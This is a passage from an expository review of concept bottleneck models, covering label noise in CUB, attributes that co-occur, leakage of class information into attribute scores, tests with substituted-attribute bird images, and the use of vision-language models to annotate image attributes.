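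Suppose the model gives the labelled answer a probability of $\pi$. Cross-entropy pushes the model towards the label with a strength of $1-\pi$, and the preference loss with an average strength of $(1-\pi)^2$. If the model is 90% sure that a wing is striped, a wrong "no" label pushes with a strength of 0.9 under cross-entropy and 0.81 under the preference loss. Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels therefore distort the updates less under the preference loss. But the push from a correct "yes" label shrinks by 90%, from 0.1 to 0.01, while the push from the wrong label shrinks by only 10%. The proof compares absolute sizes, so it doesn't explain why a model trained with the preference loss should be more accurate.

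The evidence for the preference loss is therefore mainly experimental. On CUB without added errors, the preference loss raised the species accuracy of a joint bottleneck model from 75.3% to 80.0%. Penaloza and colleagues also simulated annotators who confuse related attributes, such as brown and red wings, by altering labels within a group. When each group had a 40% chance of being altered, species accuracy was 68.2% with cross-entropy and 78.0% with the preference loss.

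These models predicted the attributes much less well than the species. Penaloza and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a random image with the attribute gets a higher score than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. With the preference loss, the AUC fell from 0.95 without added errors to about 0.70 at the 40% error level, where cross-entropy gave 0.65. The preference loss therefore protects the species prediction far better than the meaning of the attributes. Some of the gain may also come from randomly intervening on 25% of the attributes during training, which Penaloza and colleagues report doing for the preference-loss models.

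Anyone who finds wrong labels can correct them and retrain the model. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a way to estimate what the retrained weights would be, so that correcting a few labels doesn't require training from scratch. This could help after an audit like the one of CelebA, but somebody has to find the errors first.

### Errors that don't behave like coin flips

Flipping each label independently is easy to control, but it produces labels that no annotator would give. If a bird has one of CUB's 15 belly colours and each label has a 20% chance of flipping, the bird is labelled with 3.6 belly colours on average. An annotator is more likely to replace one colour with a similar one, and to repeat the mistake on the next bird of the same species.

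*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that labelling errors depend on how hard the item is, who labels it and under what circumstances. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) tests the effect of item difficulty by degrading the images. In one example, speckles gradually fill the gaps in a handwritten digit until it is easy to mistake for another. The researchers then know why a particular image gets wrong labels. They corrupt class labels, but the same approach would suit attributes, since a blurred tail should lead to more errors than a sharp one.

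Two of the bird experiments use somewhat more realistic errors. Park and colleagues also corrupted labels within groups such as wing colour. Accuracy fell about as much as with independent flips, and attribute predictions were slightly worse at high error rates. Penaloza and colleagues used the CUB workers' certainty ratings to decide how often to flip each label, from 10% for the most certain answers to 40% for the least certain. Species accuracy was 73.3% with cross-entropy and 79.3% with the preference loss, both close to the results without added errors. Both experiments still changed labels at random, so the errors largely cancel out over many photographs.

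The baseline labels in these experiments also have no added errors, but they may still be wrong for some images. For CUB, they are the majority-vote labels, which assign the same attributes to every image of a species. A model that does well after 20% of the labels are flipped has therefore recovered each species' assigned attributes, which may not match what a given photograph shows.

Saralajew and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of real annotators' errors. When they trained their joint bottleneck model on the workers' own answers, about 18% of which differ from the class-level labels, its species accuracy fell from 72.6% to 58.2%. The joint model of Park and colleagues still reached 69.2% after 20% random flips. This comparison is rough, because the two studies used different networks and some of the workers' departures from the majority are correct, but it gives no reason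 to think that random flips lower species accuracy more than real annotators' labels do.

An annotator who can't see a feature must either guess or leave the label blank. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) finds that wrong labels are more harmful than missing ones. On one of its datasets, hiding 90% of the attribute labels left task accuracy essentially unchanged and lowered attribute accuracy by only 1.8 points. This supports giving annotators a "not visible" option, at least where the remaining labels are reliable.

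Errors that are the same for every image of a class can reduce accuracy less than random errors do. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to fill in the CUB attributes for each species and trained a bottleneck model on its answers. They report that the answers agreed with the original labels only 21.8% of the time. (Random answers to yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so this figure probably doesn't count every yes and no.) The model still identified species with 68.5% accuracy, compared with 50.4% when 20% of the labels were flipped at random. A wrong label shared by every photograph of a species can still help to distinguish that species from others, although any explanation that uses the label will be wrong.

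## Does a high score on the labels show that the model has learned the attribute?

Even if every label is correct, high attribute accuracy shows only that a model's answers match the labels on the test images. A model can match them without detecting the attribute, because it may detect another property that occurs in the same images or infer the answer from a different part of the picture. Its attribute scores can also carry extra information about the class, which attribute accuracy doesn't measure.

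### Attributes that always occur together

Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs of German traffic signs show stop signs. Stop signs are octagonal and have the word STOP on them, and no other German sign has either attribute, so none of the photographs shows one attribute without the other.

| | Says STOP | Doesn't say STOP |
|---|---|---|
| Octagonal | 50 | 0 |
| Not octagonal | 0 | 950 |

Consider a detector whose yes-or-no answer depends only on these two attributes. It amounts to a rule with one answer per cell, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. To match the "octagonal" labels, a rule must answer yes in the top-left cell and no in the bottom-right cell. The photographs don't constrain its answers in the empty cells, which leaves four rules that get every label right:

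- yes if the sign is octagonal
- yes if it says STOP
- yes if both are true
- yes if either is true

The four rules agree on every photograph, so we can't tell from accuracy which one the model follows. More photographs of the same kind would only increase the counts of 50 and 950. We need at least one image for each empty cell, such as a blank octagon and a round sign with the word STOP.

A handful of such images is enough to distinguish the rules but hardly affects accuracy. Suppose snow covers the lettering on four of the stop signs and the labels are image-level, so the top row becomes 46 and 4. A model that reads only the lettering gets "octagonal" wrong on those four signs, but its accuracy is still 99.6%. In general, if the labels of two attributes differ on a share $q$ of the images, a perfect detector of one attribute scores $1-q$ on the other. Somebody has to look at the conflicting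 images separately to notice the problem. With class-level labels, the snowy signs would go back into the top-left cell.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, used a dataset with this structure, in which each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 always has its own colour. They computed concept activation vectors for the ten digits and the ten colours, and found that each digit's vector was most similar to the vector for its colour. They count this as a success because the vectors reflect a real relationship in the data. But the vector for "2" may have as much to do with colour as with shape, since the probes for "2" and for its colour were trained on identical labels.

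The pairing doesn't have to be perfect. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, consider a model that detects some attributes perfectly and uses them as clues to another attribute, which it never looks for. Suppose there are $s$ clues, each of which occurs in at least a share $\beta$ of the images and gives the right answer with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. They derive the bound

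$$\text{error} \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

With ten clues that each occur in 30% of images and are 95% reliable, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8%. The second term is the chance that an image contains none of the clues, assuming they occur independently. A bird's attributes don't occur independently, so the formula is a rough guide for real data.

Varied training data should make such clues less reliable. Raman and colleagues trained models on between 25% and 100% of the attribute combinations in a dataset, then measured how much a model's predictions differed between images with the same label for an attribute. The difference shrank with more combinations, and with half of them it fell to 0.06 for pictures of simple shapes and 0.14 for CUB. This measure also rises when a model simply misclassifies an image, so it doesn't isolate the use of clues.

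### Predictions from the wrong part of the picture

A person who says that a bird has a yellow bill has normally looked at the bill, but a model could infer the colour from the rest of the bird. Margeloiu and colleagues found signs of this in 2021 with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction.

Raman and colleagues tested whether a model looks in the right place by covering parts of the picture. On CUB, they blacked out the area around one body part and measured how much the predicted probabilities of that part's attributes changed. They then blacked out unrelated parts and measured the change in the same probabilities. If the model looks in the right place, its predictions should change a lot when the relevant part is covered and hardly at all when another part is. The table gives the average change in the predicted probability.

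| Model | Relevant part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free concept bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 |

Even an ideal detector would have small numbers in the middle column, because most attributes are absent from most birds and covering the tail shouldn't change a correct "no" for "purple tail". If a fifth of the labels are yes, it would average only about 0.2 for the relevant part. But it would average close to zero for unrelated parts, whereas all four models' outputs changed almost equally for both. In a separate check on tail colour and shape, Raman and colleagues considered only predictions with at least 75% confidence, and even large masks over the tail changed those predictions little.

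The models did better on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the attributes are whole objects such as bowls and spoons. These objects predict one another less reliably than the parts of a bird do. Covering the relevant object changed the ordinary bottleneck's predictions by 0.144, compared with 0.095 for an unrelated object.

Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models and probabilistic bottlenecks, which represent each attribute with a probability distribution over lists of numbers instead of a single list. The bird results give little support for this recommendation. Both kinds of model reacted less when an unrelated part disappeared, but they also hardly reacted when the relevant part did.

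In a further experiment, Raman and colleagues removed the incentive to use clues. They drew pictures with a triangle or a square at each of several positions and chose each shape independently, so one position carried no information about another. They then searched for the pixel changes outside a position that most altered the prediction for that position. The models had perfect attribute accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but these changes moved the predicted probability by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. The experiment shows that irrelevant pixels can change the answer, but it gives little evidence of how often they do so in normal use, because such a search can produce pictures that would never occur in practice.

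Saralajew and colleagues tested this more directly with a patch experiment on ordinary photographs. A network trained on class-level labels predicted most body, wing and tail attributes from the bird's head.

If a branch hides the tail, a model can sensibly infer the tail's colour from the rest of the bird, as a birdwatcher might. Raman and colleagues reply that the prediction then reflects a correlation instead of the presence of the attribute, so it no longer explains the class. If the model inferred "yellow bill" from the species, citing the yellow bill as a reason for predicting that species is circular.

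### Birds with one attribute replaced

The strongest test for both problems is to change one attribute of a bird and leave the rest alone. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) did this with generated images in *SUB*. An image generator given the prompt "blue jay with a yellow crown" tends to draw an ordinary blue jay, so they had it generate two pictures together from the same random starting point. One prompt described the altered blue jay, and the other described a bird that the generator easily draws with a yellow crown. The method averages the two generation processes wherever they are similar, strongly at first and then less and less, so the crown carries over to the blue jay but the two pictures end up separate. They then discarded the second picture.

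They selected the images in several steps:

1. They generated 20 pictures of each CUB species and kept the 33 species that a bird classifier recognised every time.
2. They kept the 45 attributes that a vision-language model could identify in CUB photographs with at least 90% accuracy. Pairing these with the species gave 1,485 combinations.
3. They generated 500 images per combination, removed those in which the vision-language model didn't see the new attribute, and kept the 50 images with the most confident answers. Combinations with fewer than 50 suitable images dropped out, which left 831.
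4. Volunteers checked 40 images per attribute. Bader and colleagues removed attributes that were clearly present in fewer than 90% of these, along with individual combinations that had gone wrong.

The final set has 38,400 images, covering 33 species, 32 attributes and 768 combinations. (The abstract's figure of 45 attributes is from before the last filter.) Volunteers judged 98.9% of the labels correct for the 17 attributes that are also on Koh and colleagues' list. For the same attributes in CUB, the worker who saw the photograph agreed with a class-level "yes" only 57.5% of the time.

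Bader and colleagues tested bottleneck models on those 17 attributes. They measured how often a model detected the new attribute and how often it correctly left out the one that the new attribute had replaced. The table shows the second measure as the share of cases in which the model still reported the old attribute.

| Model | Training labels | Reported the new attribute | Still reported the old attribute | Attribute accuracy on CUB photographs |
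|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent | class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
| Bottleneck, joint | class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
| Concept embedding | class-level | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| Bottleneck, independent | image-level | 32.8% | 26.4% | 81.6% |
| Bottleneck, joint | image-level | 27.1% | 32.9% | 83.4% |
| People | none | 94.0% | 3.2% | not applicable |

When an attribute in the picture had been changed, the two models with about 96% accuracy on ordinary photographs were more likely to predict the old attribute than the new one. For a blue jay with a yellow crown, one bottleneck model predicted exactly the attribute vector of a normal blue jay. Image-level labels made the models less likely to predict the old attribute, but no better at detecting the new one.

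Bader and colleagues point out that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin flip would. This comparison is a little unfair because the new attribute is always present in these images, so a model that has learned to predict that rare attributes are absent will do badly. A bottleneck model with a separate network for each attribute detected the new one in 0.4% of cases and never predicted the old one, so it probably predicted "absent" almost every time. We therefore need both columns to judge a model.

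Vision-language models had the same difficulty. They chose one value from each attribute group, or "none", so random choice would find the new attribute 9.3% of the time. The best of the six, EVA-CLIP, found it 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. The six models chose the old attribute in 18% to 27% of cases. Even on ordinary CUB photographs, they matched about 78% of the labels for the attributes used in SUB, only slightly more than the 73% expected from random choice.

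Some of the drop may come from the switch to generated pictures. Attribute scores on generated birds without a substitution would show how much. The volunteers found that some pictures no longer resembled their species, though 27 of the 33 species were recognisable more than half the time. I don't think either issue explains why a model would report a blue crown on a bird with a yellow one, especially since the filters favoured images in which the new attribute was easy to see.

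### Class information hidden in the attribute scores

Leakage occurs when an attribute prediction carries information about the class beyond whether the attribute is present. This can happen because most bottleneck models pass on scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no answers.

Recall that the original German attribute list can't distinguish "turn left ahead" from "turn right ahead", so a model that passes on exact zeros and ones gets at most half of a balanced set right. Now suppose a joint model gives "main colour blue" a score of 0.95 on left-turn signs and 0.85 on right-turn signs. Both scores count as yes, so attribute accuracy is 100%. The final layer can then compute

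$$\text{left-turn score} = 100 \times (\text{blue} - 0.90),$$

which is +5 for a left-turn sign and −5 for a right-turn sign. If a positive score means "left", every sign gets the right class. The model has stored the direction of the arrow in the score for "blue".

Training encourages this. A model that can't tell the signs apart has a task loss of about 0.69 per image. The leaky scores reduce that to about 0.01 but raise the concept loss for "blue" from nearly zero to an average of 0.11. With $\lambda = 1$, the total loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.11.

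The problem appears when a person sets an attribute score by hand. If someone sees that a right-turn sign is blue and sets the "blue" score to 1, the left-turn score becomes +10 and the model answers "left", even though the person set the attribute correctly.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that models trained on attributes do learn scores that carry extra information, and that the natural remedies don't fully work. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez examined why final layers trained on predicted probabilities classify better than those trained on true labels but respond worse to interventions. They blamed attribute lists that are too short for the task, as with the turn signs, and attribute predictors that aren't expressive enough. One remedy, rounding every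 score to 0 or 1 before computing the class, would stop the leak through "blue", but the model would again confuse the two signs.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient if it keeps all the information about the attribute, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Attribute accuracy only measures whether the attribute can be read from the score, so it tests sufficiency but not minimality.

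Researchers have since proposed several direct measures. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's task accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true attributes. For the turn signs, leakage is 100% − 50%, or 50 percentage points. This measure can't detect leakage on CUB with class-level labels, because every species has its own vector and the best possible accuracy is therefore 100%. With image-level labels, Saralajew and colleagues report 58.2% accuracy for the bottleneck model and 37.5% for the best classifier on the workers' answers, so leakage is about 21 points, or less if that classifier falls short of the true maximum.

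A second approach uses mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a formula for concept-task leakage, which compares what an attribute's predicted score reveals about the class with what its true label reveals:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{I(\text{score},\ \text{class}) - I(\text{label},\ \text{class})}{H(\text{class})},$$

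where $H$ is the initial uncertainty about the class. Negative results count as zero. For the two turn signs, the label "blue" says nothing about the class and the leaky score settles it, so the result is 1, the maximum. A companion measure, inter-concept leakage, compares how much two predicted attributes reveal about each other with how much their true labels do.

Skirzyński and colleagues computed both for four types of model, with one training run each. Concept-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic one. The fourth model, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image, not from its attributes. A low leakage score therefore doesn't guarantee that the attributes explain the class.

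Debole and colleagues test whether a model's attribute predictions contain class information that the true labels lack. They sort the attributes by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, starting with the weakest, where there should be the least class information. For each number $\ell$, they train one classifier to identify the class from the true labels of the first $\ell$ attributes and another to identify it from the model's predictions for the same attributes. If the second classifier does better, the difference counts as leakage. The final score is the average of these differences over all values of $\ell$, scaled to a maximum of 1.

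Leakage also lets a model assign two images different classes while giving the same attributes as its explanation. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, searched for pixel changes, too small for a person to notice, that alter a bottleneck model's predicted class but none of its attribute predictions. They succeeded for 57.4% of CUB test images, compared with 16.2% for a standard attack that ignores the attributes.

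### Swapping the parts of two models

If a model stores the arrow's direction in its score for "blue", another model is unlikely to use the same code. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) base a test on this idea in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They train several joint bottleneck models from different random starting points, then connect one model's attribute predictor to another's final layer. If both models use the attributes in the ordinary sense, the combination should still work.

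On CUB, five models identified the species almost as often with each other's final layers (70.2% of photographs) as with their own (70.7%). But on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, a five-class task where chance is 20%, the result depended on $\lambda$, the weight of the attribute labels in training.

| Weight of the attribute labels ($\lambda$) | Task accuracy, own final layer | Task accuracy, swapped final layer | Attribute accuracy |
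|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

Task accuracy stayed almost perfect even when the attribute predictions no longer reliably matched the labels. Exactly four of the ten attributes are true in each picture, so a model that always answered no would get 60% attribute accuracy, which is higher than either model in the lower rows.

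As a remedy, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also trained each attribute predictor with five final layers at once, hiding a random fifth of the attributes from each layer. This makes a private code less useful, because it has to work for all five layers. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the remedy raised swapped accuracy from 26.1% to 48.6%.

They conclude that attribute detection on CUB is mostly reliable. I'm more cautious, because the swap only detects codes that differ between models. If two models both infer tail colour from the bird's head, they will give similar answers and their parts will be interchangeable. The SUB and masking results suggest that many bird models share such shortcuts.

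Predictors that score well on average can also disagree about a single image. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five predictors gave "grey legs" probabilities of about 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Most real attribute lists are incomplete, so a model limited to the listed attributes will be inaccurate, and few people will use it. He proposes that leakage is benign if the model's representations keep the class information that the attributes lack, and if the information about each attribute sits in a known component that an intervention can change without disturbing the rest.

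For the turn signs, a model could store the arrow's direction in a separate, unnamed number and leave the score for "blue" alone. Confirming that the sign is blue would then do no harm. To encourage this arrangement, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \text{average of } L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big),$$

where $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the model's representation after someone replaces all the predicted attributes with the true ones. The term penalises a model that still gets the class wrong after these corrections.

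He tested this on CUB with only 22 attributes. An independently trained bottleneck model, which should have little leakage, identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model with 500 additional unnamed numbers did so 73.3% of the time and also responded better to interventions. The hybrid model's attribute predictions had an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.939 for the independently trained model.

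The hybrid also seemed to use the attributes similarly. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two final layers, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two training runs of the non-leaky model shared 4.5. Without the additional loss term, the hybrid shared only 2.0.

This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to ruin interventions, but weaker evidence about explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga says that with an incomplete list, any model can explain its predictions only partially, so the more accurate one is preferable. But a model that uses only the 22 attributes bases its whole decision on them, even if the decision is often wrong. In the hybrid, much of the accuracy comes from the unnamed numbers, and nobody can say what they stand for. The choice depends on whether the user mainly needs a correctable classifier or a full account of its decisions.

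Benign leakage also doesn't solve the problems with co-occurrence and location. The hybrid's AUC measures how well its predictions match the labels, so it would be just as high if the model inferred the bill's colour from the rest of the bird. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that learning such shortcuts is a legitimate safety concern, but regards it as a general weakness of neural networks.

### Which labels the tests need

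The swap test and the leakage measures need only attribute and class labels, so researchers can run them on almost any dataset used to train a bottleneck model. The other tests need data that most attribute datasets lack.

| Question | Data needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scores carry extra class information? | attribute and class labels | CUB, with image-level labels for the surplus-accuracy measure |
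| Does the prediction depend on the right part of the picture? | the location of each part or object | part centres in CUB, boxes around objects in COCO |
| Does the model notice an attribute on an unfamiliar kind of object? | images that recombine known attributes, with labels that people have checked | SUB |
| Which of two co-occurring attributes does the model detect? | images that show each attribute without the other | shapes drawn by a program |

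Part locations are probably the easiest addition to an existing set of photographs, because an annotator who is already judging a bird's bill can also click on it. They don't help with attributes that belong to the whole object, such as size.

Images with new combinations of attributes are harder to get. Kronenberger and Haselhoff could draw artificial traffic signs in new combinations, but generating bird images required a new method, and Bader and colleagues kept at most a tenth of the images generated for each combination.

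With simple shapes, a designer can control co-occurrence directly. Opsahl and Antun's program, ConceptShapes, draws two shapes whose combination determines the class, and adds attributes such as the colours of the shapes and the background. A setting $s$ between 0.5 and 1 controls how closely the attributes follow the class. At 1, the class determines every attribute, as with class-level labels, and at 0.5 the attributes are independent of the class. Opsahl and Antun used 0.98 in their main experiments, where a model that recognised the class and looked up its usual attributes would get about 98% of them right. A setting of 0.5 would better test whether a model detects the attributes themselves.

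## Can vision-language models replace human annotators?

Vision-language models can label pictures far more cheaply than people can. In *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) used a single consumer graphics card to have three such models answer 67 yes-or-no questions about each of 8,000 photographs, about 1.6 million answers in total. Having five people describe every photograph in CUB would take about as many answers.

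### Three ways to get a label from a model

CLIP contains two networks. One turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $E_V(x)$, and the other turns a phrase $t_j$ into a list of the same length, $E_T(t_j)$. The score for attribute $j$ is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$s_j = \frac{E_V(x) \cdot E_T(t_j)}{\|E_V(x)\|\,\|E_T(t_j)\|}.$$

CLIP scores how well an attribute matches an image, but it doesn't supply a cut-off for turning that score into a yes or no. A stop sign might score 0.27 for "octagonal" and a no-entry sign 0.24 (invented figures), and somebody has to choose the cut-off. Label-free bottleneck models avoid this decision by training each neuron to reproduce the score. To compare CLIP with human labels, Debole and colleagues fitted a cut-off for each attribute using true labels from part of the test set. Their results for CLIP therefore rely on some human help that a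 user without annotations wouldn't have.

The detector Grounding DINO takes a phrase and draws a box around the matching part of an image. *VLG-CBM* (2024) uses these boxes to make yes-or-no labels and drops the doubtful ones. A person can check a box more easily than a bare label, since a "yellow bill" box drawn around a foot is obviously wrong. Researchers can also train on the cut-out region alone, so that the model can't rely on the background.

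The third way is to ask a model directly whether a picture has an attribute. Debole and colleagues asked LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about images in words, one question per attribute and picture, and told it to reply only with yes or no. If it replied with something else, they prompted it once more, and if that also failed, they recorded a no.

### Agreement on birds, faces and computer-generated scenes

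Debole and colleagues compared the three annotators with existing labels on three datasets. For CUB, they used the 112 class-level attributes. For CelebA, they used 39 of the 40 attributes and made the remaining one, "Male", the class to predict. For Shapes3D, they used the 42 attributes that the generating program recorded, and the class to predict was whether the scene contained a red pill shape. They fixed the attribute lists in advance so that every machine label could be compared with a reference label.

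Precision is the share of an annotator's yes labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the attributes present that the annotator labels yes.

| Annotator | CUB: precision | CUB: recall | CelebA: precision | CelebA: recall | Shapes3D: precision | Shapes3D: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
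| LLaVA | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Surprisingly, the simplest pictures gave the worst results. Debole and colleagues suggest that computer-generated scenes look too different from the models' training images, since those images surely included colours and shapes. The vocabulary probably also contributed. The eight sizes run from "miniscule" through "slightly big" to "enormous", and a person who saw one picture without the others couldn't reliably tell "big" from "very big" either. But 30 of the 42 attributes are colours, so the size names can't explain most of the failure. CLIP had an advantage on this dataset because it could answer yes to only one attribute per group.

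The table's figures are hard to compare across datasets. Debole and colleagues call them macro averages, which normally means averaging the results for yes and no labels. An annotator that ignored the pictures and always said no would then have a recall of 0.5, and LLaVA's 0.13 on Shapes3D would be far worse. The Shapes3D figures make more sense if they describe yes labels only. LLaVA's yes answers would then have been right 13% of the time, about the same as random yes answers, since five of the 42 attributes (12%) are true in each scene.

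Low scores on CelebA are partly due to unreliable reference labels. Two people who labelled the same faces disagreed on about half of them for "High Cheekbones", so a low score on that attribute is weak evidence that a model annotates poorly.

### Did the annotators know the species?

LLaVA's results on CUB look excellent, but each prompt named the class ("This is an image of", followed by the class name) before asking about the attribute, according to an appendix by Debole and colleagues. A model given the name "cardinal" can use what it learned about cardinals from text. Since the CUB labels are class-level, such an answer will often match the label even if a branch hides the part in question.

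Debole and colleagues don't say whether they asked Grounding DINO about all 112 attributes for every photograph. If they asked only about the attributes listed for the bird's species, false positives would be impossible and precision would be close to 1 whatever the detector did.

A comparison with human annotators suggests that class information affected Grounding DINO's scores. If a fifth of the labels are yes, a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90 mean that Grounding DINO matched about 97% of the class-level labels. The CUB workers, who looked at the same photographs, matched about 82%. Some of the workers' mismatches correctly describe the photograph, so an annotator that relied on the photograph alone would produce them too. In tests by Bader and colleagues, six vision-language models matched only about 78% of the labels on ordinary CUB photographs. The precision of 0.97 is therefore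 weak evidence that a detector can tell whether the bird in a particular photograph has a striped tail.

### Accurate classes from inaccurate attributes

Debole and colleagues then trained bottleneck models on each set of labels. They scored class predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. They scored attribute predictions with AUC, averaged over all the attributes in the list.

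| Source of the attribute scores | CelebA: class F1 | CelebA: attribute AUC | CUB: class F1 | CUB: attribute AUC | Shapes3D: class F1 | Shapes3D: attribute AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CLIP scores, used directly | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Model trained to reproduce CLIP scores | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
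| Model trained on Grounding DINO labels | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Model trained on LLaVA labels | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

On CelebA, every model trained on machine labels predicted the class at least as well as the model trained on human labels, but was much worse at predicting the attributes. The final layer can still predict the class if the 39 attribute scores together contain enough information about it, even when individual scores are wrong. For example, if the "Wearing Necktie" score is high for nearly all men, with or without a tie, it helps the classifier but misleads anyone who reads the explanation.

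The rows differ in more than their label source. The models that use CLIP scores have CLIP's image network, which is much larger than the network in the model trained on human labels, so part of the gain in class accuracy probably comes from the network. On CUB, most of the models start from a network already trained to recognise the 200 species. In the model trained on reference labels, the attribute layer takes in the 200 numbers that were originally this network's species scores. Each attribute is a weighted sum of those numbers, which is close to looking it up in a species table. An AUC of 0.91 on class-level labels is what we would expect from that design.

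Debole and colleagues also checked whether each learned score stands for one attribute. They trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees) to recover the true attributes from the learned scores, and recorded the share $P_{ij}$ of score $i$'s total usefulness that went to attribute $j$. With $k$ attributes, the disentanglement of score $i$ is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij} \log_k P_{ij},$$

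which is 1 if the score helps with a single attribute and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. On Shapes3D, the average was 0.99 with the program's labels and 0.28 with CLIP scores. The CLIP-based score for "green object" also responded to green floors, green walls and lime objects. CLIP had apparently noticed that something in the picture was green but not what, and a model trained on its scores learned the same vague attribute.

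### An area below one half

Many of the attribute AUCs in the table are below 0.5, the value expected from random scores. An AUC of 0.17 would mean that an image with the attribute scores lower than an image without it 83% of the time. Swapping yes and no in LLaVA's labels would then give a fairly good training set for Shapes3D, but it's hard to see why a model would recognise colours and give the opposite answers.

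The AUC depends only on the order in which the scores rank the images, so adding an offset or multiplying by a positive weight doesn't change it. Debole and colleagues explain CLIP's low AUC values by saying that suitable weights and offsets turn its scores into good predictions. Only a negative weight could raise the AUC, and it would mean that a low similarity to "black wing" is a sign of a black wing.

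A second inconsistency is that Debole and colleagues report a recall of 0.67 for LLaVA's CelebA labels but, in a separate appendix, an AUC of 0.54. The two should be equal, because for yes-or-no labels the AUC is the average of the recall on yes labels and the recall on no labels, which is also the usual definition of macro recall.

At least one of the figures must measure something other than its name suggests, unless they come from different images. It could be the area under a precision–recall curve, where an uninformative score would get the attribute's frequency instead of 0.5. On Shapes3D that baseline would be about 0.12, and all the values in the table are above it. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which measure was used. The main finding holds either way, because on CelebA the human-labelled model scores far above the others on the same measure, while its class score is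 no better than theirs.

### Newer models, and attributes that people missed

CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA-Phi3 date from 2021 to 2024. Debole and colleagues expected larger models to label better but left them out because of the cost. Hrynenko and colleagues used the somewhat newer open models Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, which have 4 to 11 billion parameters. Their photographs come from VISPR, a collection of Flickr images labelled for 67 kinds of private information. For example, a picture is labelled "hair colour" if it reveals somebody's hair colour.

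The prompt included the attribute's definition from the human annotators' instructions. The models rarely missed an attribute that a person had marked, and their "absent" labels nearly always matched the human ones. Their "present" labels were much less reliable, because the models often marked attributes that the person hadn't. Qwen did best on 64 of the 67 attributes.

Some of those extra reports could be correct. Three people had labelled the collection, with one person per photograph, so each of them checked about 7,000 photographs against a list of over 100 attributes and could easily have missed some. Hrynenko and colleagues therefore took the five attributes on which the three models agreed most by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. For each attribute, they drew 50 photographs that all three models had marked "present" and the original annotator had marked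 "absent", and had two people judge them again.

| Attribute | Fleiss' kappa among the models | Cases in which the models were right | Most common mistakes by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.69 | 64% | animals, drawings of people |
| Gender | 0.68 | 18% | statues, drawings of people |
| Hair colour | 0.65 | 22% | drawings of people, statues |
| Spectators | 0.64 | 70% | groups of people not watching an event |
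| Face (partial) | 0.58 | 40% | fully visible faces, animals |

There were 523 such conflicts for age group. If the 50 sampled cases are typical, human annotators had missed the age group in about 335 of these photographs (64%, give or take 13 percentage points). For gender, the estimate is only about 70 omissions in 382 conflicts (18%). The models agreed with one another almost equally well on the two attributes, so agreement among models is a poor guide to whether they are right.

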